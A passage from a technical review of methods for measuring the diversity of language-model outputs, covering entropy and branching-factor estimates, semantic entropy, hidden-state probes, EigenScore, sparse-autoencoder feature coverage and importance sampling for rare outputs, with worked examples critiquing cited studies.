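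Yang and colleagues argue that a "naive" Monte Carlo estimate, which averages the negative log probabilities of the sampled tokens, systematically underestimates entropy because a small sample misses many rare outputs. They show that the estimated entropy of Llama 3 8B Instruct rose steadily as they increased the number of samples from 4 to 64. They conclude that their branching factors are best read as lower bounds.

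This can't be right as a statement about bias. The naive estimate, L, is unbiased by the definition of entropy, and their proof shows that the expected error at each token is zero. They also use L for long outputs, but divide it by length.

Skew in the estimates may explain what they observed. For example, a policy might almost always give the same short answer but ramble 1% of the time, with the ramblings having an entropy of 500 nats. Its total entropy is then about 5 nats. A batch of 50 replies has a 61% chance of containing no rambling, in which case the estimate is close to zero. If the batch contains one, the estimate is about 10 nats. Most estimates are too low, a minority are far too high, and the average is correct. Larger batches have less skew, so a typical estimate rises with the sample size. Summing exact next-token entropies doesn't help here, because the sum includes the uncertainty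 inside the ramblings only if a sampled reply rambles.

So an estimate that usually lands low is still not a lower bound. Noise in H/N raises the average of exp(H/N) above its true value. Dividing each reply by its length also adds a bias, which can go in either direction because the length depends on the tokens drawn. A certified bound needs an argument like the one about the most likely of 50 replies.

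### Why the branching factor falls along a reply

In most of the tests, the branching factor fell as the output got longer, for base and post-trained models alike. This happened even with random strings, which have no topic. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of the output with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped at the point of substitution and then generally fell again. They conclude that a model's options narrow as it conditions on text it has already written, and that post-training lowers the branching factor and speeds up its early fall. The experiment shows that post-training isn't needed for the decline. It is weaker evidence about ordinary text, because a model may behave differently when continuing from random tokens.

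Milder surprises had a similar effect. In short agent scenarios, the model was told either that all was going to plan or that there was a problem. In one scenario, for example, a cart was blocking the corridor of a warehouse where a robot was carrying a package. The bad news raised the branching factor of the next step, though only slightly in the most heavily post-trained models.

Another experiment tested whether a few words are enough to narrow a base model's output. The base Llama 3 70B model wrote the replies, but whenever its most likely next token had a low probability, the post-trained 8B model supplied one word. Most of these words came early in the reply, and the branching factor dropped quickly. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that post-training mainly steers a model onto narrow paths that the base model already contains. However, the 8B model supplied words where the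 base model was least certain, so part of the drop may come from skipping the points where the replies would have diverged.

They also cut off a reasoning model's answers at the 25th or 200th token and sampled new endings. Accuracy fell, which they interpret as the model having committed to a path. But if the same policy produces both the beginning and the new ending, the combined answers have the same distribution as ordinary ones, and so the same expected accuracy. The drop must come from chance or another difference in the set-up.

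### Wording, meaning and length

A low branching factor can still allow a huge number of texts. At 1.2 choices per token, there are effectively 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 83 million, possible 100-token replies. Almost all of that variation could be in wording. As with reasoning traces and answers, the entropy over texts is the entropy over meanings plus the average entropy of the wording within a meaning class. The entropy over texts is therefore an upper limit on the entropy over meanings, and often a very loose one. *Semantic Uncertainty* gives the example of a model answering a question about the capital of France with "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 40% and "London" 10%. The entropy is 0.94 nats over texts but 0.33 nats over meanings.

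Rewording a prompt can also shift probability between answers that mean the same thing. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a model answers a medical prompt with "urgent review" with probability 0.45 and "immediate escalation" with probability 0.15. After the prompt is reworded, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase has changed, but the total probability of an urgent answer is still 0.60.

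Yang and colleagues accept that the branching factor doesn't measure meaning, and they found no consistent correlation between it and distinct-n. Averaging over tokens can also hide large differences between models. In their results on science questions, two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, had the same branching factor of 1.23, but the standard deviation of accuracy across single attempts was 27.1 for the smaller model and 14.3 for the larger one.

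The average also doesn't show where the choices occur. Over two steps, a policy with four equally likely openings and a fixed continuation for each has the same branching factor as one with two equally likely choices at each step. If the opening determines the metaphor and the second step affects only the phrasing, the first policy can produce four metaphors and the second only two.

A policy that writes longer stories will usually have a higher entropy simply because it makes more choices, so some comparisons require dividing by length. The resulting rate can be misleading in other comparisons, because a long reply full of predictable filler can score lower than a short one with fewer ideas. The result also depends on the method of averaging. Suppose half of a policy's replies have 10 tokens and a negative log probability of 20 nats, and the other half have 100 tokens and 50 nats. Averaging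 the rates of individual replies, as Yang and colleagues do, gives 1.25 nats per token and a branching factor of 3.5. Dividing the average total by the average length gives 0.64 nats per token and a branching factor of 1.9.

Raw branching factors are also not comparable between models that split text into tokens differently. If a text distribution has an entropy of 60 nats, the branching factor is 1.8 when the texts have 100 tokens and 3.3 when they have 50. At equal entropy, longer tokens therefore raise the branching factor, although Yang and colleagues describe them as lowering it. They compare model families by the ratio between the branching factors of base and post-trained models, which helps, but halving the number of tokens still squares the ratio. Entropy per byte of text avoids the problem.

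### Adding probabilities within meaning classes

*Semantic entropy* is the entropy over meaning classes, which the previous section estimated by counting the samples in each class. With token probabilities, an investigator can instead add up the probabilities of the distinct texts found in each class, as *Semantic Uncertainty* originally defined the estimate. This uses more of the available information when answers are short. For example, one sample each of "Paris" and "It's Paris" can be enough to establish that the two texts together have 90% of the probability.

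The original estimator then averages over the classes found:

SE = −(1/K) Σ ln p(c)

where K is the number of classes and p(c) is the summed probability of class c. The paper describes this as unbiased. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, point out that it isn't. The formula would be correct if each class entered the average as often as the policy produces it, but every class enters exactly once. In the Paris example it gives (0.11 + 2.30)/2 = 1.20 nats, when the true value is 0.33 and no distribution over two classes can exceed 0.69. They also object that the summed probabilities don't add up to 1, because the sample never includes every possible text. Their correction is to rescale them so that they do, and then apply the ordinary entropy formula:

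SE = −Σ q(c) ln q(c), where q(c) = p(c) / Σ p(c′)

They tested how well the two estimators separate wrong answers from right ones, using four OPT models and ten outputs per question. The score is the chance that a wrong answer has higher entropy than a right one, so guessing gives 0.5. On TruthfulQA, where answers are whole sentences, the original estimator scored between 0.41 and 0.51 and the corrected one between 0.78 and 0.90. On two datasets with shorter answers, the gain was only about 0.01 to 0.03.

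Better entropy estimates explain only part of the large gain. In practice, Aichberger and colleagues left the probabilities inside the logarithm unscaled because this worked better. That adds −ln Σ p(c) to the entropy, a term that is large when the sampled texts cover little of the total probability. The score they tested therefore combines the spread over meanings with the improbability of the texts, which may help detect errors but isn't a measure of diversity.

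Even the corrected formula is unreliable for long replies. Suppose half of a policy's stories compare time to a river and half compare it to a thief, and a sample contains one of each. Their probabilities could easily be e⁻⁴⁰ and e⁻⁴⁵, because one has a few more unusual words. The formula would then give the first class 99.3% of the weight and estimate an entropy of 0.04 nats, whereas counting the stories in each class would give the correct value of 0.69. Probability weighting works best for answers of a few words, where the sample covers most of the distribution.

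Some versions also apply length normalisation, replacing a text's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities so that long answers don't get tiny weights. *Semantic Uncertainty* reports that this had a large effect on error detection for CoQA, where answer lengths vary, and none for TriviaQA, where answers are nearly always short. The normalised weights, however, are not probabilities. For example, a six-token answer that the policy gives 10% of the time gets a weight of 0.68, while a one-token answer that it gives 50% of the time gets only 0.5.

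### Scoring replies by how well they predict each other

All these methods need the policy's own token probabilities, which are often unavailable and don't exist for human writing. *I've Seen How This Goes* proposes using the probabilities of a separate base model instead. If replies resemble each other, a model with some of them in its context should assign the next one a higher probability.

The method places the prompt and n replies one after another in the context of a base model θ. The *progressive conditional surprise* of the k-th reply is its negative log probability given the replies before it, in bits per byte:

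aₖ = −log₂ θ(rₖ | p, r₁, …, rₖ₋₁) / (bytes in rₖ)

where p is the prompt. The calculation is repeated for many random orders of the replies, and the results are averaged. The last value, aₙ, is how surprising a reply remains after the model has seen all the others. Random characters would also remain surprising, so the method multiplies aₙ by a coherence term C. This is 2 to the power of minus the average surprise per byte when θ sees each reply alone with the prompt. The product is the *Decan score*:

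D = C × aₙ

Before it is divided by the number of bytes, the average surprise is a cross-entropy, so with independent replies it can't fall below the policy's entropy. A low value is therefore good evidence that the replies are alike, but similar replies can also get a high value if the base model's predictions don't capture what they have in common.

The paper tests the score on sets of ten replies with a known structure. The first three columns of numbers use Qwen2.5-3B as the base model.

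| Set of replies | Surprise alone | Surprise after nine others | Coherence | Score (Qwen2.5-3B) | Score (GPT-2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases of one text | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Several kinds of coherent text | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Several kinds of scrambled text | 2.36 | 1.40 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Coherent and incoherent text mixed | 1.13 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
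| Random characters | 7.18 | 6.68 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The score was meant to rank coherent variety first. Coherent variety does score above paraphrase and noise, but with both base models the mixture of coherent and incoherent replies scores highest, and with Qwen the scrambled texts also score above the coherent ones. The formula explains much of this. If the replies have nothing in common, aₙ equals h, the surprise of a reply on its own, and the score is h × 2⁻ʰ. The score then rises with h until h reaches 1.44 bits per byte, well above the value of about 0.8 for the coherent texts in the table. Making fluent text somewhat less predictable therefore raises the score even if the replies become no more different from one another.

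This is one reason the paper recommends showing the whole curve of aₖ. In another test, with 20 short pieces about rain, the final surprise rose steadily from 9.3 bits per reply when all the pieces had the same format to 77.8 bits when there were ten formats. Comparisons need the same number of replies, because a base model given enough examples will learn to predict even a varied policy.

On the human-written sets from Tevet and Berant's McDiv benchmark, the score does worse than distances between sentence embeddings. The table shows the best accuracy a single cutoff achieves in telling varied sets from rephrased ones.

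| Measure | Completions of three-word prompts | Replies to comments | Story endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decan score | 84.6% | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| Sentence embeddings | 89.7% | 83.0% | 86.7% |
| Distinct-n | 74.6% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Decan score, harder subset | 78.5% | 64.9% | 63.4% |
| Sentence embeddings, harder subset | 85.0% | 75.8% | 80.3% |

For replies and story endings, the Decan score does slightly worse than even distinct-n on the full benchmark, and using a base model with 30 billion parameters didn't close the gap. Distinct-n, however, is no better than guessing on the harder subset. The Decan results may overstate how well the score works, because its formula was chosen after several candidates had been compared on the same data.

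The formula was fixed before the paper applied it to four training stages of OLMo 2 7B, with ten replies per prompt. Longer replies are easier to predict per byte, so the paper cut all replies to a prompt to the same length and dropped prompts with very short replies. This left 150 general instructions and 39 NoveltyBench prompts.

| Stage | General instructions | NoveltyBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
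| Base model | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| Preference training | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.281 | 0.303 |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for about three quarters of the total fall on the general instructions and almost two thirds on the NoveltyBench prompts. More predictable individual replies could produce this fall without any loss of variety. On the general instructions, however, the later stages' curves lie below the base model's from the second reply onwards, which suggests that the replies did become more alike. The base model was again the only one without a chat template, so format may explain part of the difference.

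Yang and colleagues found that this model's branching factor for stories also fell more from supervised fine-tuning (42.3%) than from preference training (20.5%). In a separate training pipeline, fine-tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and two kinds of preference training each lowered it further to 2.17. But for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, preference training lowered it more than fine-tuning did (25.6% compared with 14.9%), so the stage with the largest effect can differ even within one model family.

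## Reading diversity from hidden states and internal features

Access to a model's activations adds two options to the methods so far. The first is to predict from a single pass through the model how varied its replies to a prompt would be, which reduces the number of replies that need to be sampled. The second is to sample replies as usual but compare them by the activations they produce, instead of by a separate model's embeddings or a judge's labels.

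In principle, the diversity of a model's replies can be predicted from its hidden states on the prompt. These states are identical for every sample, and together with the weights and the sampling settings they determine the whole distribution over replies. The replies differ only because of the random draws that follow. But a probe usually reads only one hidden state, at one token and one layer, and computes a weighted sum of its entries. How much of the distribution this can recover has to be tested by experiment.

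### Semantic entropy probes

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes to predict the entropy over meaning classes. They went through these steps:

1. For each training question, let the model answer once, taking the likeliest token at every step, and store the hidden state at one token and one layer.
2. Draw ten more answers at temperature 1 and sort them into classes by two-way entailment.
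3. Calculate the plug-in entropy of the class shares.
4. Label each question "high" or "low", using the threshold that keeps entropies closest to the average of their own group, measured by squared distance.
5. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the hidden state h:

P(high | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. For a new question, the probe needs only one hidden state. Kossen and colleagues tried the hidden state at the last token of the question, which doesn't require generating an answer, and the one at the last token of the answer.

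The two-way label suits the original purpose of detecting wrong answers, but it discards much of the information needed to measure diversity. If six questions have entropies of 0, 0, 0.33, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.3 nats, the threshold falls between 0.33 and 1.4. The fourth and sixth questions then get the same label, although their effective numbers are 4 and 10. A regression that predicts the entropy itself would keep that difference.

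A probe's AUROC is the chance that it gives a random high-entropy question a higher score than a random low-entropy one. Guessing gives 0.5. The short-answer tests used four question sets and four models: Llama 2 with 7 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini. Probes that read the end of the answer reached an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the questions, and usually did better in later layers. Probes that read the end of the question did slightly worse. Probes at both positions also worked for full-sentence answers from Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, although the best layer was then more often in the middle of the network.

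A useful baseline for these scores is the sampling method that takes the least compute, which is to draw two answers and check whether they agree. Suppose two answers differ 80% of the time on high-entropy questions and 5% of the time on low-entropy ones. Predicting high entropy whenever they differ would have an AUROC of 0.875, well within the range of the probes. A probe applied to the question still takes less compute, but it may add little when generating two short answers is practical.

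Kossen and colleagues trained probes on all but one of the question sets and tested them on the one left out. On the new set, entropy probes detected wrong answers better than probes trained directly on correctness, by an average of 2 to 11 AUROC points out of 100, depending on the model. On familiar sets, the two kinds did about equally well. Methods that drew ten extra answers per question still did better than either kind of probe. These comparisons only measure how well the methods detect wrong answers, so they don't establish how well a probe predicts entropy on a new kind of prompt.

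### Later tests and the limits of the labels

A model can give the same wrong answer every time, so an entropy measure can track diversity accurately and still detect errors poorly. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) calculates semantic entropy from five answers to each question in TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. The entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with a score of only 0.58, because models often repeated the same misconception every time. Probes trained on correctness scored between 0.77 and 0.92. A poor result at error detection therefore isn't evidence that an entropy measure fails to measure diversity, and a good result is only indirect evidence that it succeeds.

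The same applies to a test on code. In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) trained entropy probes for three models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters, grouping programs by what they do instead of by entailment. The probes' scores correlated with passing the tests at between −0.20 and −0.48, about as weakly as simpler entropy measures did. Resampling until the probe's score was low enough reduced accuracy on one benchmark, HumanEval, by 3 to 10 percentage points, because it often replaced a correct program with a wrong one.

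Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, used larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and QwQ-32B, and a more detailed prediction target. They sampled several next steps for a partly finished solution, grouped those that entailed each other, and trained a small neural network on the hidden states of each step. The network predicts what share of the sampled steps have the same meaning as the one it reads. This share is closer to a measure of diversity than a high-or-low label is. If the predicted shares were accurate, averaging their negative logarithms over the sampled steps would give the entropy over meaning classes.

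Dong and colleagues also used the predictions to decide when a large model can accept a step drafted by a smaller one. This made generation 2.7 times as fast for one model and 2.1 times as fast for the other. The speed-up suggests that the predictions are useful, but this test would not detect an inaccurate share that leaves the final answer unchanged.

Their labels are also too high for rare meanings, because each step counts as a match for itself. If ten sampled steps include one whose meaning has a true probability of 1%, its label is at least 10%. Counting matches only among the other nine steps would remove this bias, since those nine are independent of the step being labelled.

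Ten-sample entropy labels, by contrast, tend to be too low, as tests by McCabe and colleagues showed. Adding training prompts averages out the random errors in the labels but not this bias, so the probe learns to predict the entropy estimated from ten samples. For stories, the probe may have nothing to learn, because if ten samples nearly always have ten different plots, nearly every prompt gets the same label.

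An investigator can avoid the bias by drawing two replies to each training prompt and labeling the pair 1 if they belong to the same class and 0 otherwise. On average this label equals Σ pᵢ², the chance that two replies match, however many classes there are. A probe trained on enough prompts can estimate that chance. The inverse of that chance is the number of equally likely classes that would produce it. This number depends more on common classes than the entropy-based effective number does. When nearly all pairs differ, estimating the chance of a match takes many prompts.

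All of these tests used tasks with correct answers. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) applies the method to an agent that searches the web, but its tasks are still questions. The spread of the agent's answers may also reflect gaps and conflicts in the search results. Good accuracy on trivia is weak evidence that a probe can predict which creative prompts will get varied replies.

### Information about alternatives

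A probe can predict entropy even if the hidden state doesn't contain any particular alternative reply, because it might only detect that the question is obscure. Several studies have looked specifically for information about the other replies the model could have given.

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) estimate the distribution over final answers at each token of a finished reply. They replace the token with each of its likely alternatives, sample new endings, and weight the resulting answers by their probabilities. In one reply by GPT-3.5, the most likely answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until the 34th token, when almost all the probability moved to Mia Sara.

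Analyzing a single reply this way takes millions of tokens, so *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a linear probe could predict the distribution from the hidden state at the same token. The test used Llama 3.2 3B and ten algebra problems. The table shows the KL divergence between the sampled distribution and each prediction, where lower is better.

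| Prediction | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All answers equally likely | 1.53 |
| Always the most common answer | 0.85 |
| Probe on Gemma 2 2B reading the same text | 0.19 |
| Probe on Llama 3.2 3B itself | 0.11 |

Hidden states from another model, Gemma, give most of the improvement, so that part comes from the text written so far. The rest may come from information that only Llama's own states contain, as Zur and colleagues suggest, but it could also arise because Gemma is smaller. Zur and colleagues also tested the probes on new tokens but not on new problems. Neighbouring tokens usually have similar distributions over answers, so a probe could do well just by tracking the position in the reply.

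In their second experiment, they added a vector to the activations to push the model towards a chosen answer and measured how often this worked. In their main example, it worked fairly often until the reply reached the word "loss", then almost never. Across tokens, the success rate had a correlation of 0.57 with the chosen answer's original probability. This suggests that we can measure the model's remaining options by how easily it can be steered to them.

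A model's hidden states can contain information about alternatives it doesn't use. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to find paths through graphs, each with two correct paths and a decoy that shared no nodes with them. They compressed the hidden states for the prompt into a short code, did the same for each path, and measured how much information the codes shared. When a model found one correct path, its states had 7.6 times as much information about the other correct path as about the decoy. For longer paths, the ratio was only 1.45.

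These ratios are averages over many graphs, and they don't measure how likely the model is to take the other path. A policy that always took the same path could have the same ratio. Hidden states can overstate output diversity because they may contain information about alternatives that sampling would almost never produce.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a narrow choice already present in the activations for the prompt. They sampled 50 replies to each of eight open-ended prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", from the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B. For every prompt, the post-trained model covered fewer topics than the base model, and its most common topic made up a larger share of its replies.

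They then asked the post-trained model to answer and to report whether someone else had written the start of its answer. After the model had freely chosen a food, they replaced the stored activations for the user's message with those from a request to describe haggis. The model could then wrongly report that someone else had written the start of its answer, even if the swap came after the answer had ended. For each of the eight topics, similar swaps had this effect at some point in the reply. This is good evidence that the activations for the prompt contain information about the intended topic, but weaker evidence about how the model chose that topic, because the swap came after the choice.

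### Checks for a probe

A probe can score well by detecting only the type of prompt. In tests by Kossen and colleagues, the scores for Llama 2 7B on biomedical questions were very high even in early layers. They suspected that the probe was picking out yes-or-no questions, which have few possible answers. Suppose half of the questions are yes-or-no, and 10% of these have high entropy, compared with 70% of the rest. A probe that detects only the question type would have an AUROC of 0.81. Scoring each type separately would reveal the problem, because the AUROC within each would be 0.5.

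Length offers a similar shortcut. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicts with a score of 0.881 whether a program will pass its tests, compared with 0.657 from prompt length alone. It also tests a version that first removes the linear effect of prompt length from every dimension of the hidden state. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses a word count as the baseline for predicting success rates.

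Reply length also affects measured diversity, since two longer answers are more likely to differ in some detail that breaks two-way entailment. *How Much Is Left?* (2026) finds that a probe at the end of the prompt can partly predict this length. On natural-language tasks, the probe's error is 57% to 88% of a simple baseline's. An entropy probe should therefore have to outperform a prediction based on the average length of the sampled replies.

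Other checks reveal overfitting. A hidden state has thousands of dimensions, so a probe can fit a few hundred labels by accident. *How Much Is Left?* trains the same kind of probe on shuffled targets, and this probe does far worse than the real one. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reduces 2,048 dimensions to 16 and fits every preparatory step on the training questions only. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) compares probes that predict later words with a baseline that uses only word frequencies, and repeats the test on general text, where no planning is expected. The equivalent test for a diversity probe would use prompts to which the policy always gives the same answer.

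Kossen and colleagues also tested the probe more directly by changing the diversity itself. They gave Llama 2 7B a passage in which the answer was easy to find. Average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50 nats, and the probe's scores fell too, although its training questions had no passages. This is evidence that the probe responds to more than the type of question. However, scores might fall for any long prompt, so an unrelated passage of the same length would be a useful control.

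Even a probe that passes these tests applies only to the policy that produced its labels. The hidden state at the end of the prompt doesn't depend on the sampling temperature, so a probe that uses it gives the same prediction at temperatures of 0.2 and 1.5. If the true entropy differs between the two, the prediction must be wrong for at least one of them.

Further training is a bigger risk. G. and Lindsey grouped hidden states by the entropy of the next token and averaged each group. The averages formed a smooth curve in both the base and post-trained models, but the two curves lay in almost perpendicular directions, so a probe that measures entropy along one would detect little along the other. The difference was nearly as large within the post-trained model when it processed another model's replies instead of its own, so a probe should be applied only to replies written by the policy under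 study. The experiment measured the entropy of single tokens, and entropy over meanings might transfer better, but it is safer to assume that a probe needs new labels after each training stage.

The most useful test of a probe for tracking diversity collapse is to sample again from both policies on the same prompts and check whether the change in the probe's predictions matches the change in the sampled entropies. A probe that has learned which prompts usually get varied replies could rank the prompts correctly for both policies and still miss a drop in entropy across all of them.

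*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* points out that a probe's ability to read information doesn't show that the model uses it. G. and Lindsey found that pushing the post-trained model's activations along the entropy curve barely changed its output entropy, while pushing them along a similar curve for surprise, meaning how unlikely the latest token was, did change it. If the information a probe reads has no effect on the output, changing that information won't make the replies more varied, even if the probe predicts well.

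Sampling can show how often a probe's predictions of diversity hold, though this doesn't guarantee that the replies to any individual prompt are diverse. Suppose an investigator takes 60 random prompts that the probe marks as varied, draws ten replies to each, and finds at least three meaning classes every time. The investigator can then be 95% confident that the same would happen for at least 95% of the prompts the probe marks as varied, provided the prompts come from the same source and the policy stays the same.

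### EigenScore

The second use of activations starts with replies that someone has already sampled. In *INSIDE* (2024), Chen and colleagues treat the model's own hidden states as embeddings of its replies and measure their spread. For n replies, they calculate an n × n covariance matrix Σ, whose entries are larger for replies with similar embeddings. *EigenScore* is based on the logarithm of its determinant:

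E = (1/n) ln det(Σ + αI)

The small constant α keeps the determinant above zero, and I is the identity matrix. *INSIDE* interprets the log determinant as the differential entropy of the embeddings. For a normal distribution, the two are equal up to scale and a constant. Differential entropy describes a volume in the embedding space and can be negative, so it doesn't convert into a number of ideas the way entropy over classes does.

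The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so the score is very sensitive to duplicates. The example below uses the invented similarities between the four metaphors (three about water and one about a thief) as covariances, then replaces the third metaphor with an exact copy of the first.

| Replies | Vendi Score | EigenScore, α = 0.001 | EigenScore, α = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four different replies | 2.48 | −0.57 | −0.58 |
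| One replaced by a copy | 2.15 | −1.82 | −3.55 |

A duplicate reply lowers the Vendi Score slightly but has a large effect on EigenScore, and the size of that effect depends mostly on an arbitrary constant, α. Duplicates are common among short answers, so EigenScore may largely reflect how many identical texts the sample contains. EigenScores are comparable only if they are computed with the same α, layer and number of replies.

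Chen and colleagues designed the score to detect false answers, and *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) uses it for the same purpose with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Before anyone uses the score to measure diversity, it should pass a test like the one Tevet and Berant built for other measures, which uses sets of replies whose diversity is known in advance.

### Sparse autoencoder features

EigenScore gives one number with no indication of what differs between the replies. A *sparse autoencoder* can provide that information. It is a small network that approximates each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For a hidden state x, it calculates feature activations z and a reconstruction x̂:

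z = max(0, xW), x̂ = zWᵀ

The matrix W has many more columns than x has dimensions, and each column defines one feature. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ, where the second term keeps most activations zᵢ at zero. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, used such features to measure the diversity of training data. One of their features was most active on questions about robbery, another on questions about cheating in tests, and a third on the word "According". A language model decided which features were relevant to the task. A feature counts as present in a text if its highest activation over all the tokens exceeds a threshold δ. *Feature activation coverage* is then

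FAC = relevant features present in the data set / relevant features present in a reference set

Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on several data sets for detecting toxic requests. Coverage correlated with the models' performance at 0.95, while measures based on words, syntax or embeddings correlated only weakly. In a further experiment, they generated examples for 30%, 60%, 90% or all of the features missing from the original data. Performance rose at each step, even when the total stayed at 200 examples, which is stronger evidence that coverage itself matters.

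This is good evidence that coverage helps in choosing training data, but not yet evidence about the diversity of a policy's replies to one prompt. The data sets contain many different requests, and the experiments measured how useful the data was rather than how varied people found it.

The measure also needs a change before it can be applied to a single prompt. Suppose policy A gives the same reply ten times, and that reply lists three metaphors: a river, a thief and a weaver. Policy B gives one metaphor per reply. A reference set written by people contains all three metaphors and a fourth, a candle.

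| Feature | Policy A, replies with feature | Policy B, replies with feature | Chance that two of B's replies differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowing water | 10 | 5 | 56% |
| Theft | 10 | 3 | 47% |
| Weaving | 10 | 2 | 36% |
| Candle | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Both policies have a coverage of 75%, although A never varies. Coverage doesn't measure how often a feature appears or whether features appear in the same reply, and longer replies have more chances to activate each feature. A better measure of variety across replies is the chance that two replies differ on a feature, which is zero for every feature under A.

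The result also depends on the dictionary. A large one might have separate features for rivers, tides and streams, while a small one has a single feature for moving water. According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), an autoencoder recovers concepts less reliably if they are absent or very rare in its training activations. It is therefore most likely to miss unusual ideas, which matter most for richness.

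The share of features that activate also depends on the layer. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) counts how many features ever activate on reference sets of increasing size. With several thousand prompts, more than 99% of features activated at least once in some first-layer dictionaries, but the share was lower in deeper layers. Two training runs on the same data can also produce different features, according to work cited in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

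Li and colleagues found effects of this kind in their own results. Raising δ reduced the number of missing features, and performance was best at intermediate values. When they generated training data for Qwen2 7B, features from Llama 3.1 8B outperformed Qwen's own by 1.6 to 5.1 points. They also warn that features from a single layer may not be enough for complex reasoning, which can depend on several layers.

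A comparison between policies should use the same dictionary, threshold and number of replies for both, with replies of similar length. Repeating the comparison with a second dictionary, trained from a different random start, and with another layer shows whether the ranking of the policies depends on those choices. If the ranking reverses, the difference in coverage is due more to the dictionary than to the policies. Reading the replies that activate a feature is also necessary, because a feature for the word "According" could make two policies look different when their ideas are the same.

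To test whether a feature affects which idea the model chooses, the investigator has to suppress the feature during generation and sample again. With 100 replies in each condition, a fall in the share of river replies from 80% to 60% would be about three standard errors, which is large enough to detect. A much smaller effect could easily be missed. The shares can also change because suppressing the feature damages the text, so a useful control is to suppress an unrelated feature of similar strength and check that the shares stay the same.

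## Estimating the chance of outputs too rare to sample

Suppose a policy compares time to a candle once in a million replies. A sample of 1,000 replies has a 99.9% chance of missing this comparison, although it counts towards the policy's richness. Estimating its probability by counting, with a relative standard error of 10%, would take about 100 million replies. Outputs this rare can still matter when a model is widely used. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a one-in-a-million reply appears about 2,500 times a day.

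### Random prompts and random replies

The literature uses "rare output" for two different probabilities. One concerns random prompts to a model that always picks its likeliest token (temperature 0). If D is the distribution of prompts, M(x) is the model's answer and A is the set of rare outputs, this probability is

Pr[M(x) ∈ A], with x drawn from D

The other concerns random replies to one fixed prompt:

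Pr[y ∈ A], with y drawn from π(· | x)

Only the fixed-prompt probability describes within-prompt diversity, which is zero at temperature 0.

The choice makes a large difference. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B replied harmfully to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 replies per request at temperature 1, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. Some of these may be judging errors, because a judge that wrongly flags one reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63% of the requests.

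The mathematics is the same in both settings. Once the random numbers used for sampling are fixed, generating a reply is a deterministic calculation, so those numbers can be treated as the random input. Importance sampling and splitting, described below, therefore work for both prompts and replies, but accuracy measured in one setting doesn't carry over to the other.

### An example of importance sampling

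*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a different distribution Q, chosen to make the rare output more common, and then corrects for the change. Each draw that produces the rare output counts with a weight of D(x)/Q(x):

p̂ = (1/n) Σ [D(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)] × 1[M(xᵢ) ∈ A]

The last factor is 1 if the output is in A and 0 otherwise. Over many runs, p̂ averages to the true probability p if Q can produce every input that leads to the rare output.

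Suppose each prompt contains a six-digit code, all million codes are equally likely, and the model answers "candle" for five of them. Four of the five begin with 777. Suspecting this, an investigator draws half the codes from the 1,000 that begin with 777 and half from the full million. Each code beginning with 777 has a weight of about 0.002, and every other code has a weight of 2. The table compares this design with three others, using 1,000 draws each.

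| Codes drawn from | Chance of an estimate of zero | Estimate from a single hit | Average over many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full million | 99.5% | 1,000 per million | 5 per million |
| Half from 777, half from the full million | 13.5% | 2 per million | 5 per million |
| Half from 222, half from the full million | 99.75% | 2,000 per million | 5 per million |
| Only 222 | 100% | – | 0 |

With the 777 design, a typical run has two hits and gives an estimate of 4 per million. The fifth code turns up in only one run in 2,000, and then adds 2,000 per million to the estimate. With the 222 design, the search has missed every relevant input, so almost every run returns zero, even though the estimator is still unbiased.

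### Searching for inputs

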